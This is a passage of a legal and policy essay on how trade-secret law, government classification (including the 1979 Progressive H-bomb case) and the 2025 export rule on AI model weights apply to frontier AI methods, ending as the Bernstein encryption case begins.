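The defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing in a memo that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gave the fine as $25,000. Either fine is a tiny fraction of what prosecutors said the designs had cost Google.

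Both sides appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is challenging his remaining convictions, according to MLex's October article *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The appeals court can reinstate the verdict without another trial if it decides that a reasonable jury could have found the intent Chhabria thought unproven.

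On 19 October, before the appeal was decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan; on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it; and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The law it used allows sanctions for significant theft of American trade secrets and did not require officials to convince a jury that anyone had meant to help Beijing. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

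Sanctions can make it harder for these companies to raise money or buy technology. They don't retrieve anything Ding may have shared.

### What trade secret law leaves free

If Google had posted the 105 documents on its website, Ding could have copied them without stealing a trade secret. Officials who think publication is dangerous would need a law other than trade secret law to prevent it.

Competitors may also discover the same thing themselves, as DeepSeek apparently did with some of the ideas behind o1. The law also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it, as Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors did with OpenAI's models.

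The law is less clear about distillation, in which a customer trains a model on another model's answers. The customer is learning from a product it paid for, although the seller's terms of use often forbid such training. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complained of might count as misrepresentation. But Anthropic would also have to identify a secret that the Chinese companies obtained this way, which could be difficult because it sells Claude's answers to anybody with an account.

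Employees are also free to use their general skills in a new job. An engineer who has learned at one company to tell when a training run is going wrong can use that judgement at the next. But the exact settings that fixed a failing run may be a trade secret, even if she has them only in her memory. Engineers and their employers cannot always tell general skill from a trade secret.

Outsiders who publish a leaked trade secret may owe damages if they knew that someone had obtained it improperly. But judges are wary of forbidding publication to protect business interests, because such an order is a prior restraint. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane from posting internal Ford documents on his website, even though Ford said they contained trade secrets and Lane probably knew that the employees who supplied them had broken their duty to the company.

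### Reports to officials

Since 2016, federal law has barred prosecution or suits under trade secret law against people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing if they file it under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees. An employer that leaves it out cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee who signed the agreement.

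An engineer at an AI company could therefore give a regulator confidential test results that she thought showed a crime. She would not have this protection if she gave them to a newspaper. The protection also would not clearly cover reporting a danger that broke no law, and much frontier AI research is dangerous but legal.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of that gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who found the same evidence while improving a product might not qualify.

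### When staff move to a competitor

Ding left evidence because he copied files. A researcher who only remembers what worked leaves much less, so her employer may prefer to delay her move to a rival rather than try to prove later what she told it.

In California, a company generally cannot stop an employee from leaving for a competitor. State law voids contracts that stop people from working in a lawful profession or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024 this has expressly applied to agreements signed in other states. California courts have also refused to block a new job on the theory that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can restrict someone's work only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows, and cannot override a state's ban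 on such restraints.

British courts will enforce a non-compete agreement if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable, so DeepMind could reportedly use such agreements with some of its British staff. In California, the company can pay employees through a notice period, but it cannot use a non-compete to stop them from leaving for OpenAI the next day.

A researcher who spends a year away from the field falls behind. The British clause is a poor tool for a government worried about a foreign rival, because it expires on a fixed date and the employer can waive it.

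### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in California in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's source code and its methods for building data centres quickly. According to xAI, some of the engineers had copied confidential files before they left.

In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file another. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did, but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI, beyond hiring them, told them to take the secrets or acquired or used the secrets itself.

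The ruling makes it harder for a company that loses staff to a rival to sue that rival. The company can search its own computers for signs of copying, as xAI did, but evidence that the rival used the secrets is on the rival's computers, and the company usually gets access to it only if the judge lets the case go ahead. The former employees are easier to sue, and a court can order them to return the files, but they have far less money than the rival.

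### Trade secrets and transparency laws

A company that invokes trade secrecy can keep a good deal from the public. It has a much weaker case against the government.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, along with a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The company first decides what to redact, and no official has to approve its decision before publication.

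Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain those reports through the state's open records law. SB 53 mostly requires disclosures about risks and safeguards, so a company can comply without revealing how it trains its models.

SB 53 may also apply to fewer models than its drafters expected. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Jared Kaplan's figures are based on the law's method of counting training operations, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold, and Anthropic would be reporting on them voluntarily.

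The European Union's AI Act covers methods more directly. Developers of general-purpose models must document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and computing use, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. OpenAI left most of this information out of its GPT-4 report. Some open models are exempt, but not those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers cannot withhold information from the AI Office on the grounds that it is a trade secret, but officials must keep what they obtain confidential, including any source code.

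The public gets only a summary of the content used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. Other companies that build products on a model receive more information about what it can do, though the developer can still withhold trade secrets. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers that break these rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

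American governments that want companies to disclose more may have to pay them for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in a pesticide company's safety data were property. If the government promised to keep such data confidential and then released it, the government might owe the company compensation. A company that submitted data knowing the law allowed disclosure had no claim to compensation. Legislators can therefore make some disclosure a condition of selling a product, but courts have not settled how much. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette.

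## Classification at work: the 1979 Progressive case

In 1979, the US government persuaded a federal judge to forbid *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, to print an article by Howard Morland. The ban lasted about six months. Morland was a freelance writer who had worked out early that year how a hydrogen bomb operates, and the government did not argue that he had seen classified documents. Trade secret law would not have helped here, because he had stolen nothing and had not promised anyone to keep the information secret.

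### The government sues

Morland wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" on assignment for the magazine. On 27 February its managing editor, Samuel Day, sent a copy to the Department of Energy, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They decided a significant part of the article was Restricted Data.

According to the district court's findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), the Energy Department's general counsel telephoned the magazine on 1 March and asked it not to publish the article. The next day another official, Duane Sewell, offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would print the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day. Judge Robert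 Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March, to last until he decided the case.

Warren first tried to get the two sides to settle. The Federation of American Scientists had urged mediation, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered to appoint two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge to review the disputed passages and report back in ten days. He also noted that many journalists feared the case would end in a ruling that permanently damaged press freedom. The offer failed, and he issued the injunction the same day.

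### Prior restraint before 1979

The Supreme Court had set the main rule in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it struck down an order that closed a newspaper for printing allegedly defamatory articles. The court held that press freedom was chiefly meant to prevent restraints before publication, and that punishment afterwards was the proper remedy for abuses. But it added that in wartime a government could surely stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops.

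In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam, and lost. In a brief joint opinion, the Supreme Court ruled only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The justices in the majority gave different reasons in separate opinions, which the House Committee on Government Operations later examined for guidance on the *Progressive* case. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. Justice Stewart's test was direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Justices White and Marshall stressed that Congress had passed no law authorising such an injunction.

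In 1979, government lawyers had the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The act also let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to break the law.

### Warren's reasoning

The magazine argued that the Act did not mention publishing, and that anyone diligent could find everything in the article from public sources. Warren rejected both points. He read "communicates, transmits or discloses" as including publication in a magazine. After studying the experts' affidavits, he concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He gave weight to the physicist Hans Bethe's testimony that the design in the manuscript was not in the public literature.

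Warren also accepted that assembling scattered facts could reveal something new. Morland needed enough expertise to ask the right questions and recognise what mattered. Warren compared him with the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

He did not think that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because the work takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example came from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on chain reactions left out of their equation the fact that neutrons released by fission cause further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

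One of his arguments is weak. He doubted that the information was easy to get because only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion. But he had just explained that a country also needs heavy industry and many experts, which alone could explain the small number.

The judge based his decision on what would happen if he was wrong. A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly blocked the article, but wrongly allowing its publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This "disparity of risk" persuaded him that the article fell within the troop-movement exception in *Near*.

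This kind of argument can justify stopping almost any publication if the possible harm is terrible enough, however unlikely it is. Brennan had ruled out restraints based on what "could" or "might" happen, yet one of Warren's findings was that publication "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed. Warren still declared that Stewart's test was met, and wrote that he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told a House subcommittee in 1980 that the government should have to prove certain and immediate harm, and that restraining material merely because of its subject was constitutionally unacceptable.

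### How the secret came out

The injunction bound only the magazine and the people connected with it. In April 1979, four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn in a letter that the government had itself released classified information in the case. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the letter identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. When *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift the injunction, his reply was classified too, and the defendants were not allowed to read it.

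In August, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out substantially the same information in a letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On 15 September the government obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley that seemed about to print the letter. The next day *The Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin printed it. Officials had not known that the Wisconsin paper had a copy.

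On 17 September the Justice Department dropped both cases. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. In a settlement a year later, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and Warren released about 95 percent of the secret court papers. He left the magazine to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

The government had also confirmed that Morland was right. To show that his article was dangerous, it filed a public affidavit in which Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore that the article "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of a hydrogen bomb. A consultant, Jack Rosengren, added that Morland had identified the design used in the American stockpile. Department rules normally forbid weapons experts to confirm or deny such articles. Without the lawsuit, a foreign scientist would have had to guess whether a freelance writer had found the real design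 or one of several plausible ones.

Secrecy had also revealed information about nuclear research early in 1942, when the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other leading nuclear scientists had stopped publishing in American journals. He inferred that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build a uranium bomb.

### What the case settled

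The case settled very little about prior restraint. An appeals court heard arguments on 13 September, but the government withdrew before the court could rule. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The Supreme Court never considered whether Warren was right. In July it had refused to speed up the appeal because the magazine's lawyers had themselves been slow.

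One district judge has held that the government may stop a private citizen from publishing nuclear weapons information that he worked out himself, and no higher court has ruled on the question. Courts also have not settled whether the Atomic Energy Act can cover a synthesis of public facts, or whether it gives writers fair warning of what they may not say.

The Department of Energy considered the law a success because two judges had enforced it. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California, asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether its real weapon was the threat of using the law. Fygi answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases." Department witnesses also acknowledged that possessing Restricted Data was not a crime and that they could not make private citizens submit their work for clearance; Day had sent in Morland's article voluntarily.

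### Restricted Data

Congress created this category in 1946. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act favoured the free exchange of basic science and would have restricted only related technical information. While a Senate committee was considering it, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The committee abandoned the distinction and made all data on certain subjects secret until officials released it. Since 1954, the definition has covered the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy.

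In his March 1979 column on the case, *‘Born Classified’*, Goodale (1979) explained that the government did not need to show that anyone had classified Morland's information or taken it from the government. It had to show only that the information met the Act's definition and that the publisher had the state of mind described in the Act.

For many years, officials were less sure that "all data" included the work of private companies. In 1947 the Attorney General thought Congress had probably meant to include such work. He suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt, but Congress never did. The question hardly arose in the 1950s, because the companies working on nuclear technology had agreed by contract to follow secrecy rules in exchange for access to government data.

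In 1960 several American companies began exploring the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that might let other countries make bomb material cheaply in small, hidden plants. Companies that did not need government data had no reason to sign a contract with the government. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy's predecessor, extended its permit rules to such companies and then drafted a regulation on privately generated Restricted Data. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer doubted that the Atomic Energy Act authorised it. The commission repeatedly revised the draft but never adopted it. In 1969 a Michigan company, KMS Industries, asked the commission about its own research on laser fusion, which had possible uses in weapons design. The commission went back to contracts, known as "no-fund" contracts, under which the government paid nothing and the company agreed to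 keep its results secret.

That history is closer to frontier AI than Morland's article is. A private company owned a valuable technology that it did not intend to publish, and the government worried about where it might spread. Officials had a statute that arguably gave them complete control, but they still preferred a signed agreement with the company.

### Classification by executive order

Most official secrets have no such statute protecting them. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) notes that executive orders govern classification almost entirely, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. The order in force in December 2026 is still Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026),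 from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, confirms that this order defines the rules. The notices ISOO had issued by 4 November do not mention a replacement.

The order allows classification only of information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most privately funded research. "Control" means the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, so an agency cannot gain control of a company's discovery just by declaring it important. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying the results of private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in them.

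An official might be able to classify an AI method that made codes much easier to break, despite the order's exclusion for basic research, but only if the government owned or controlled the method.

An employee or contractor who needs classified information undergoes a background investigation, receives a clearance and signs a nondisclosure agreement. When contractors or grantees report work of their own that they think should be classified, the responsible agency has 30 days to decide.

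Former CIA and NSA employees have a lifelong obligation to submit writings about their work for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had skipped this review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

Former officials also remain bound to secrecy after a leak. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that classified information does not enter the public domain merely because someone has leaked it. The court reasoned that a reader may doubt a rumour in a newspaper but would believe an official in a position to know.

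The *Progressive* case shows that people with access to classified information are easier to penalise for disclosing it. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote three affidavits for the court, and the laboratory investigated him for allegedly mishandling classified information in one of them. Morland and Hansen had disclosed the design of the bomb itself, but they had no clearances to lose and no employer in the weapons programme.

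Criminal law covers the more serious breaches. Under the Espionage Act, a person who gives national defence information to someone not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison. Passing it to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. Another statute, on codes and communications intelligence, expressly forbids publishing information as well as passing it on. It covers only information that a government agency has already restricted for national security.

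An official who classifies something must set a date or event for its release, usually no more than 10 years away and at most 25. Historically valuable records become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency has an exemption. ISOO (2026) lists the exemptions that an appeals panel has approved at 25, 50 and 75 years. Members of the public can ask for earlier release. Restricted Data has no automatic release date.

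Harper reports that in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 decisions to classify new information. They also made about 49 million "derivative" decisions, which apply an earlier decision to a new document. An agency that classified one AI method would soon have to treat many emails, presentations and pieces of code as secret too.

### Trade secrets and classification compared

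| | Trade secret | Classified by executive order | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The owner | An authorised official | Congress, by defining the subject; the Department of Energy can release information |
| Who is bound | People who owe the owner confidence or get the secret wrongfully | Mainly people who accepted access | Anyone, on the government's reading |
| Independent discovery | Free to use and publish | Generally free, if the discoverer had no access | Secret as well, on the government's reading |
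| Owner's freedom to publish | Complete | None without official release | None without official release |
| Duration | Until the information is generally known or the owner stops protecting it | Usually up to 25 years, sometimes 75 or more | No fixed limit |
| Main penalties | Damages; up to 10 years in prison for theft | Loss of clearance and earnings; up to 10 years for disclosure, more for helping a foreign government | Up to 10 years for disclosure with reason to expect harm; up to life with intent |
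| Review by a court | A court decides whether a secret exists | Limited; judges usually defer to the agency | When the government seeks an injunction or prosecutes |
| Compensation | The owner can recover losses from the wrongdoer | None for classification itself | None for classification itself; a board can make awards for some inventions |

### One training method, five events

Suppose an American AI company finds a training method that halves the computing needed for a model of a given quality, cutting the cost of a training run from $100 million to $50 million. If the company paid for the research and keeps the method to itself, trade secret law protects it, and no official could classify it under the present order. To see how classification would work, suppose instead that the company developed the method under a classified contract with the Defense Department.

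The company has no trade secret claim against a rival that discovers the same method through its own experiments. Ordinary classification would not bind the rival either, if it had no clearance and no government contract for the work. The first company's staff could not tell the rival that the government considered the method secret. Under an AI version of Restricted Data, the rival would be bound from the day of its discovery, possibly without realising it.

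When an employee who knows a company's secret method leaves, trade secret law lets her join a competitor and use her general skills, but not the specific method. The company would have to notice a breach and sue, and it could choose to settle. If the method were classified, she could still change jobs, but she could describe it to new colleagues only if they had clearances and a need to know. Her old employer could not release her from that duty, and if she broke it, the government could prosecute her even if the company had forgiven her.

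If a professor independently discovers a company's secret method for training a model more cheaply, trade secret law does not prevent her from publishing it, and the company loses its secret once her paper is widely read. Nor would a classified contract she never signed bind her. If officials went to court to stop the paper, they would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case without a statute like the Atomic Energy Act. Direct and immediate damage to the country would be hard to show, since readers would still need computers, data and time to use the method. The government faced the same difficulty with Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, though, and Judge Warren still ruled in its favor.

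A company may want to publish an idea it has kept secret, perhaps to attract researchers or to embarrass a rival that has just raised money on a similar one. It can publish a trade secret without anyone's permission, and it loses only its own advantage. If the idea falls under a classified contract, the company must ask the agency, which can refuse without explaining why. The two systems differ most here, because the government may still have an interest in secrecy after the company's commercial interest has ended.

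A company may refuse an agency's informal request for its trade secret. It usually cannot refuse a valid subpoena or a statute that requires disclosure, but federal officials who then leak the secret commit a crime. A contractor would already have promised to show the Defense Department its work. A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not give agencies the power to demand a company's methods. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. An agency can test a model during those 30 days without learning how the company trained it.

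If the company handed over a description of the method, an agency might try to classify its own copy or analysis. The company would still have the original and would remain free to publish it unless it had agreed to secrecy in return for something.

### What a new law would need

The government could classify the method today by buying it, or by persuading the company to sign something like the contracts of the 1960s. If the company applied for a patent, the government could forbid disclosure with a secrecy order, but the company has little reason to apply. To classify the method against the company's will, the government would need Congress to pass a law. A president could remove the ownership condition from the executive order, but the order directs officials and would not by itself create a crime or bind a company that had never accepted access to classified information.

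Congress would have to cover privately produced information explicitly, in words like those the Attorney General proposed in 1947, and specify which information it meant. A law covering "all data concerning" the design of AI models would include textbooks, university courses and thousands of published papers. A narrower law could let a named official issue a written order about a specific method, so that the company would know it was covered. But the official could issue the order only after hearing of the method, and the company could publish before then. Congress could require companies to report certain discoveries before publishing them. The Atomic Energy Act has a similar reporting requirement for people who make nuclear inventions and do not apply for patents.

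The First Amendment would be the main obstacle. White's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case left room for restraints that Congress had authorised in express and limited terms, and the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on cryptography called for precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. A law with a good chance of surviving a court challenge would probably require the government to go to a judge quickly and prove serious harm, and would exempt information that was already public. Abrams suggested such an exemption for nuclear data, based on how widely known the information was, regardless of who had released it.

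The law would also have to address compensation. The Supreme Court's pesticide decision treated trade secrets as property, so the government might owe money to a company it barred from using or licensing its own method. A company that could keep using the method but had to keep it secret might lose very little. But clearances ordinarily go only to US citizens, so the company might have to cut off access for some of the researchers who invented the method.

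Congress would also have to choose an expiry date. In 1954 the House considered a clause, which did not become law, that would have ended the secrecy of Restricted Data after three years unless officials specifically found that secrecy was still needed. Three years is a long time in AI, where competitors have often caught up within months. The Senate committee that wrote the 1946 Act had already accepted that nuclear secrets were facts that other nations "can and will discover", and that keeping them secret gave only temporary protection.

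Finally, the law would have to either cover or exempt people who discover a method independently. If it exempted them, a rival could publish the method the next week. If it covered them, a professor who had never dealt with the government could go to prison for publishing her own idea, and the courts would have to answer the question the *Progressive* case left open.

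## The 2025 export rule on AI model weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before technology leaves the country, even if a private company invented it, paid for it and never showed it to the government. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department used this power on the weights of the most advanced AI models, which developers were already keeping secret. The law firm Steptoe described the rule as the first export control on model weights. The Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply, so its effects can only be judged from its text.

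### What needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added category 4E091 to the Commerce Department's list of controlled technology. The category covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training such as fine-tuning. The bureau, which runs the department's export controls, used the amount of computation as a rough measure of a model's ability. It expected models above the threshold to make it significantly easier to threaten national security.

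Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Officials would presume against granting one if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Recipients headquartered in those countries needed no licence if they kept the weights in a secure facility outside China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules.

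Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Anyone who downloaded an open model could use at least 2 × 10^25 operations to train it further before the result might need a licence.

The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal weights worse than those anyone could download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. In late 2026, open models were only three or four months behind closed ones, so a new closed model might not have stayed subject to export controls for long.

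Under these exemptions, a company could have posted its model's weights online for the whole world without a licence, though it would probably have been refused one to install the same model on a customer's own servers in India. The bureau could accept this because the leading companies had no wish to give their best models away, so the control worked only as long as keeping them secret was profitable.

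### Security conditions abroad

Companies using the exemption for partner countries had until January 2026 to meet strict security conditions at the facilities where they stored weights. Each facility had to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

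The weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used. For each connection to those machines, the operator had to work out the data rate that legitimate use required and cap transfers at that rate. If the cap was high enough for the weights to leak within six months, people could use the connection only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface.

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fill 2 trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a connection carrying 127,000 bytes a second could leak the whole model in that time. Home broadband is usually much faster, so the stricter requirement would have applied to most ordinary connections.

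Operators also had to vet staff, run a programme to detect insider threats, and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. These requirements went well beyond the "reasonable" measures that trade secret law requires of an owner. The conditions mentioned training methods once, in a requirement that facilities protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as carefully as the weights.

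### What the rule added to company secrecy

The rule would have changed little for a company that kept its weights in the United States. The company needed no licence to store them there, and the rule did not require it to improve its security merely because it held them. The company would still have decided how to protect them from hackers.

The main change would have been that a company needed the government's permission or an exemption to share its weights abroad, even with a foreign partner it trusted completely.

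The rule also added penalties under the 2018 Act. A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the department alone is responsible for enforcement. If Linwei Ding had sent model weights to Shanghai, prosecutors could have charged him with exporting them without a licence. They would have had to prove that he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he meant to help the Chinese government, which they failed to prove in the espionage case against him.

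### What it left alone

The rule put no new limits on selling access to a model over the internet, so it would not have prevented distillation. It also did not control papers or algorithmic insights, apart from the storage requirement for proprietary techniques. The bureau reasoned that foreign rivals could often look up or reverse engineer a model's architecture, but could not use the model without its weights. To train their own model, they would need thousands of advanced chips, which other parts of the rule restricted.

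This reasoning underrated methods. The bureau attributed the lead of closed models partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances" that made models more capable with the same amount of computing. A rival that learned those methods could do more with the chips it had. The rule might also have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, as might California's SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

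### Withdrawal and replacement

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) adds that industry and American allies had protested. The complaints Steptoe and Morrison Foerster report concern the whole rule, which dealt mostly with chips, so it is unclear from the withdrawal whether officials thought the control on weights was a mistake.

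The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, GAO examined whether the department should have reported its decision to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the promise not to enforce the rule as a rule that Congress was entitled to review. The planned repeal was not yet ready for review because the department had not carried it out. In February 2026 the department sent a replacement to the White House for approval, then withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

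On 19 November 2026 a new rule finally removed most of the old one, including category 4E091, and put no other control on weights in its place. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round chip export limits by renting computing power in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

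Chip controls can slow even a foreign developer that already knows how to train a good model. They also remain useful after a model's weights are published, because running a model at scale takes computing power too. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still help only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

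### Why published research is free of export control

The exemption for open weights followed the general principle that the Commerce Department's export regulations do not apply to published technology, meaning information that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Journal articles, public websites and talks at open conferences all count as publication. An author who intends to publish a manuscript can also send it to a foreign editor or referee without a licence. Some encryption software can remain controlled even after publication.

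A related exclusion covers fundamental research, which the regulations define in much the same way as President Reagan's 1985 directive. It applies only if the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion lets a university laboratory discuss unfinished work with foreign students before publishing any of it.

Company scientists can also qualify if they are free to publish. But a paper under Google DeepMind's six-month embargo for "strategic" research probably would not qualify until the company cleared it for release. Because of the exclusions, export officials have more power over research that companies keep secret than over research they publish. The arms export rules of the 1970s gave cryptographers no such protection for papers they had not yet published.

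The exclusions exist for both practical and constitutional reasons. A licence can't keep foreigners from reading something available to everyone, and requiring permission to publish would be a prior restraint.

### Foreign researchers and deemed exports

Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If someone in the United States shows or explains controlled, unpublished technology to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Green card holders and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign for this purpose.

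A company usually does not need a licence to discuss technology with its foreign staff if the technology is not on a control list. An AI company can therefore usually tell them about an unlisted training method, even an extremely valuable one.

A hypothetical company in San Francisco has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a secret method for training the next one. The 2025 rule would have applied to the model's weights. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical future rule that also lists the method and requires a licence for every country, with no exemption for employees.

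| Person | Access to the weights under the 2025 rule | Told the method under the 2025 rule | Told the method if it were listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, permanent employee | No licence, because the rule exempted such staff | No licence | Licence |
| Chinese citizen visiting for the summer | Licence | No licence | Licence |
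| British employee in the London office | No licence if the weights were stored securely enough | No licence | Licence |

The exemption for permanent employees mattered because AI companies recruit from around the world. Without it, a company might have had to deny some engineers access to the weights of the model they were building. Staff who only typed questions into the model would have been unaffected, because they would have seen its answers but not its weights.

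A control on methods would be harder for a company to comply with than a control on weights. The company could keep the weights on a few machines, but its engineers discuss methods in meetings, messages and code reviews. It would have to apply for licences, exclude some of its staff from those discussions or publish the method. Under the present exclusions, publishing the method would let anyone use it, including the foreign rivals the control was meant to keep it from.

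### The Bernstein litigation

If the government tried to close that gap by licensing publication, it would face the question Daniel Bernstein raised in a 1995 lawsuit. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department had told him he needed an arms export licence.

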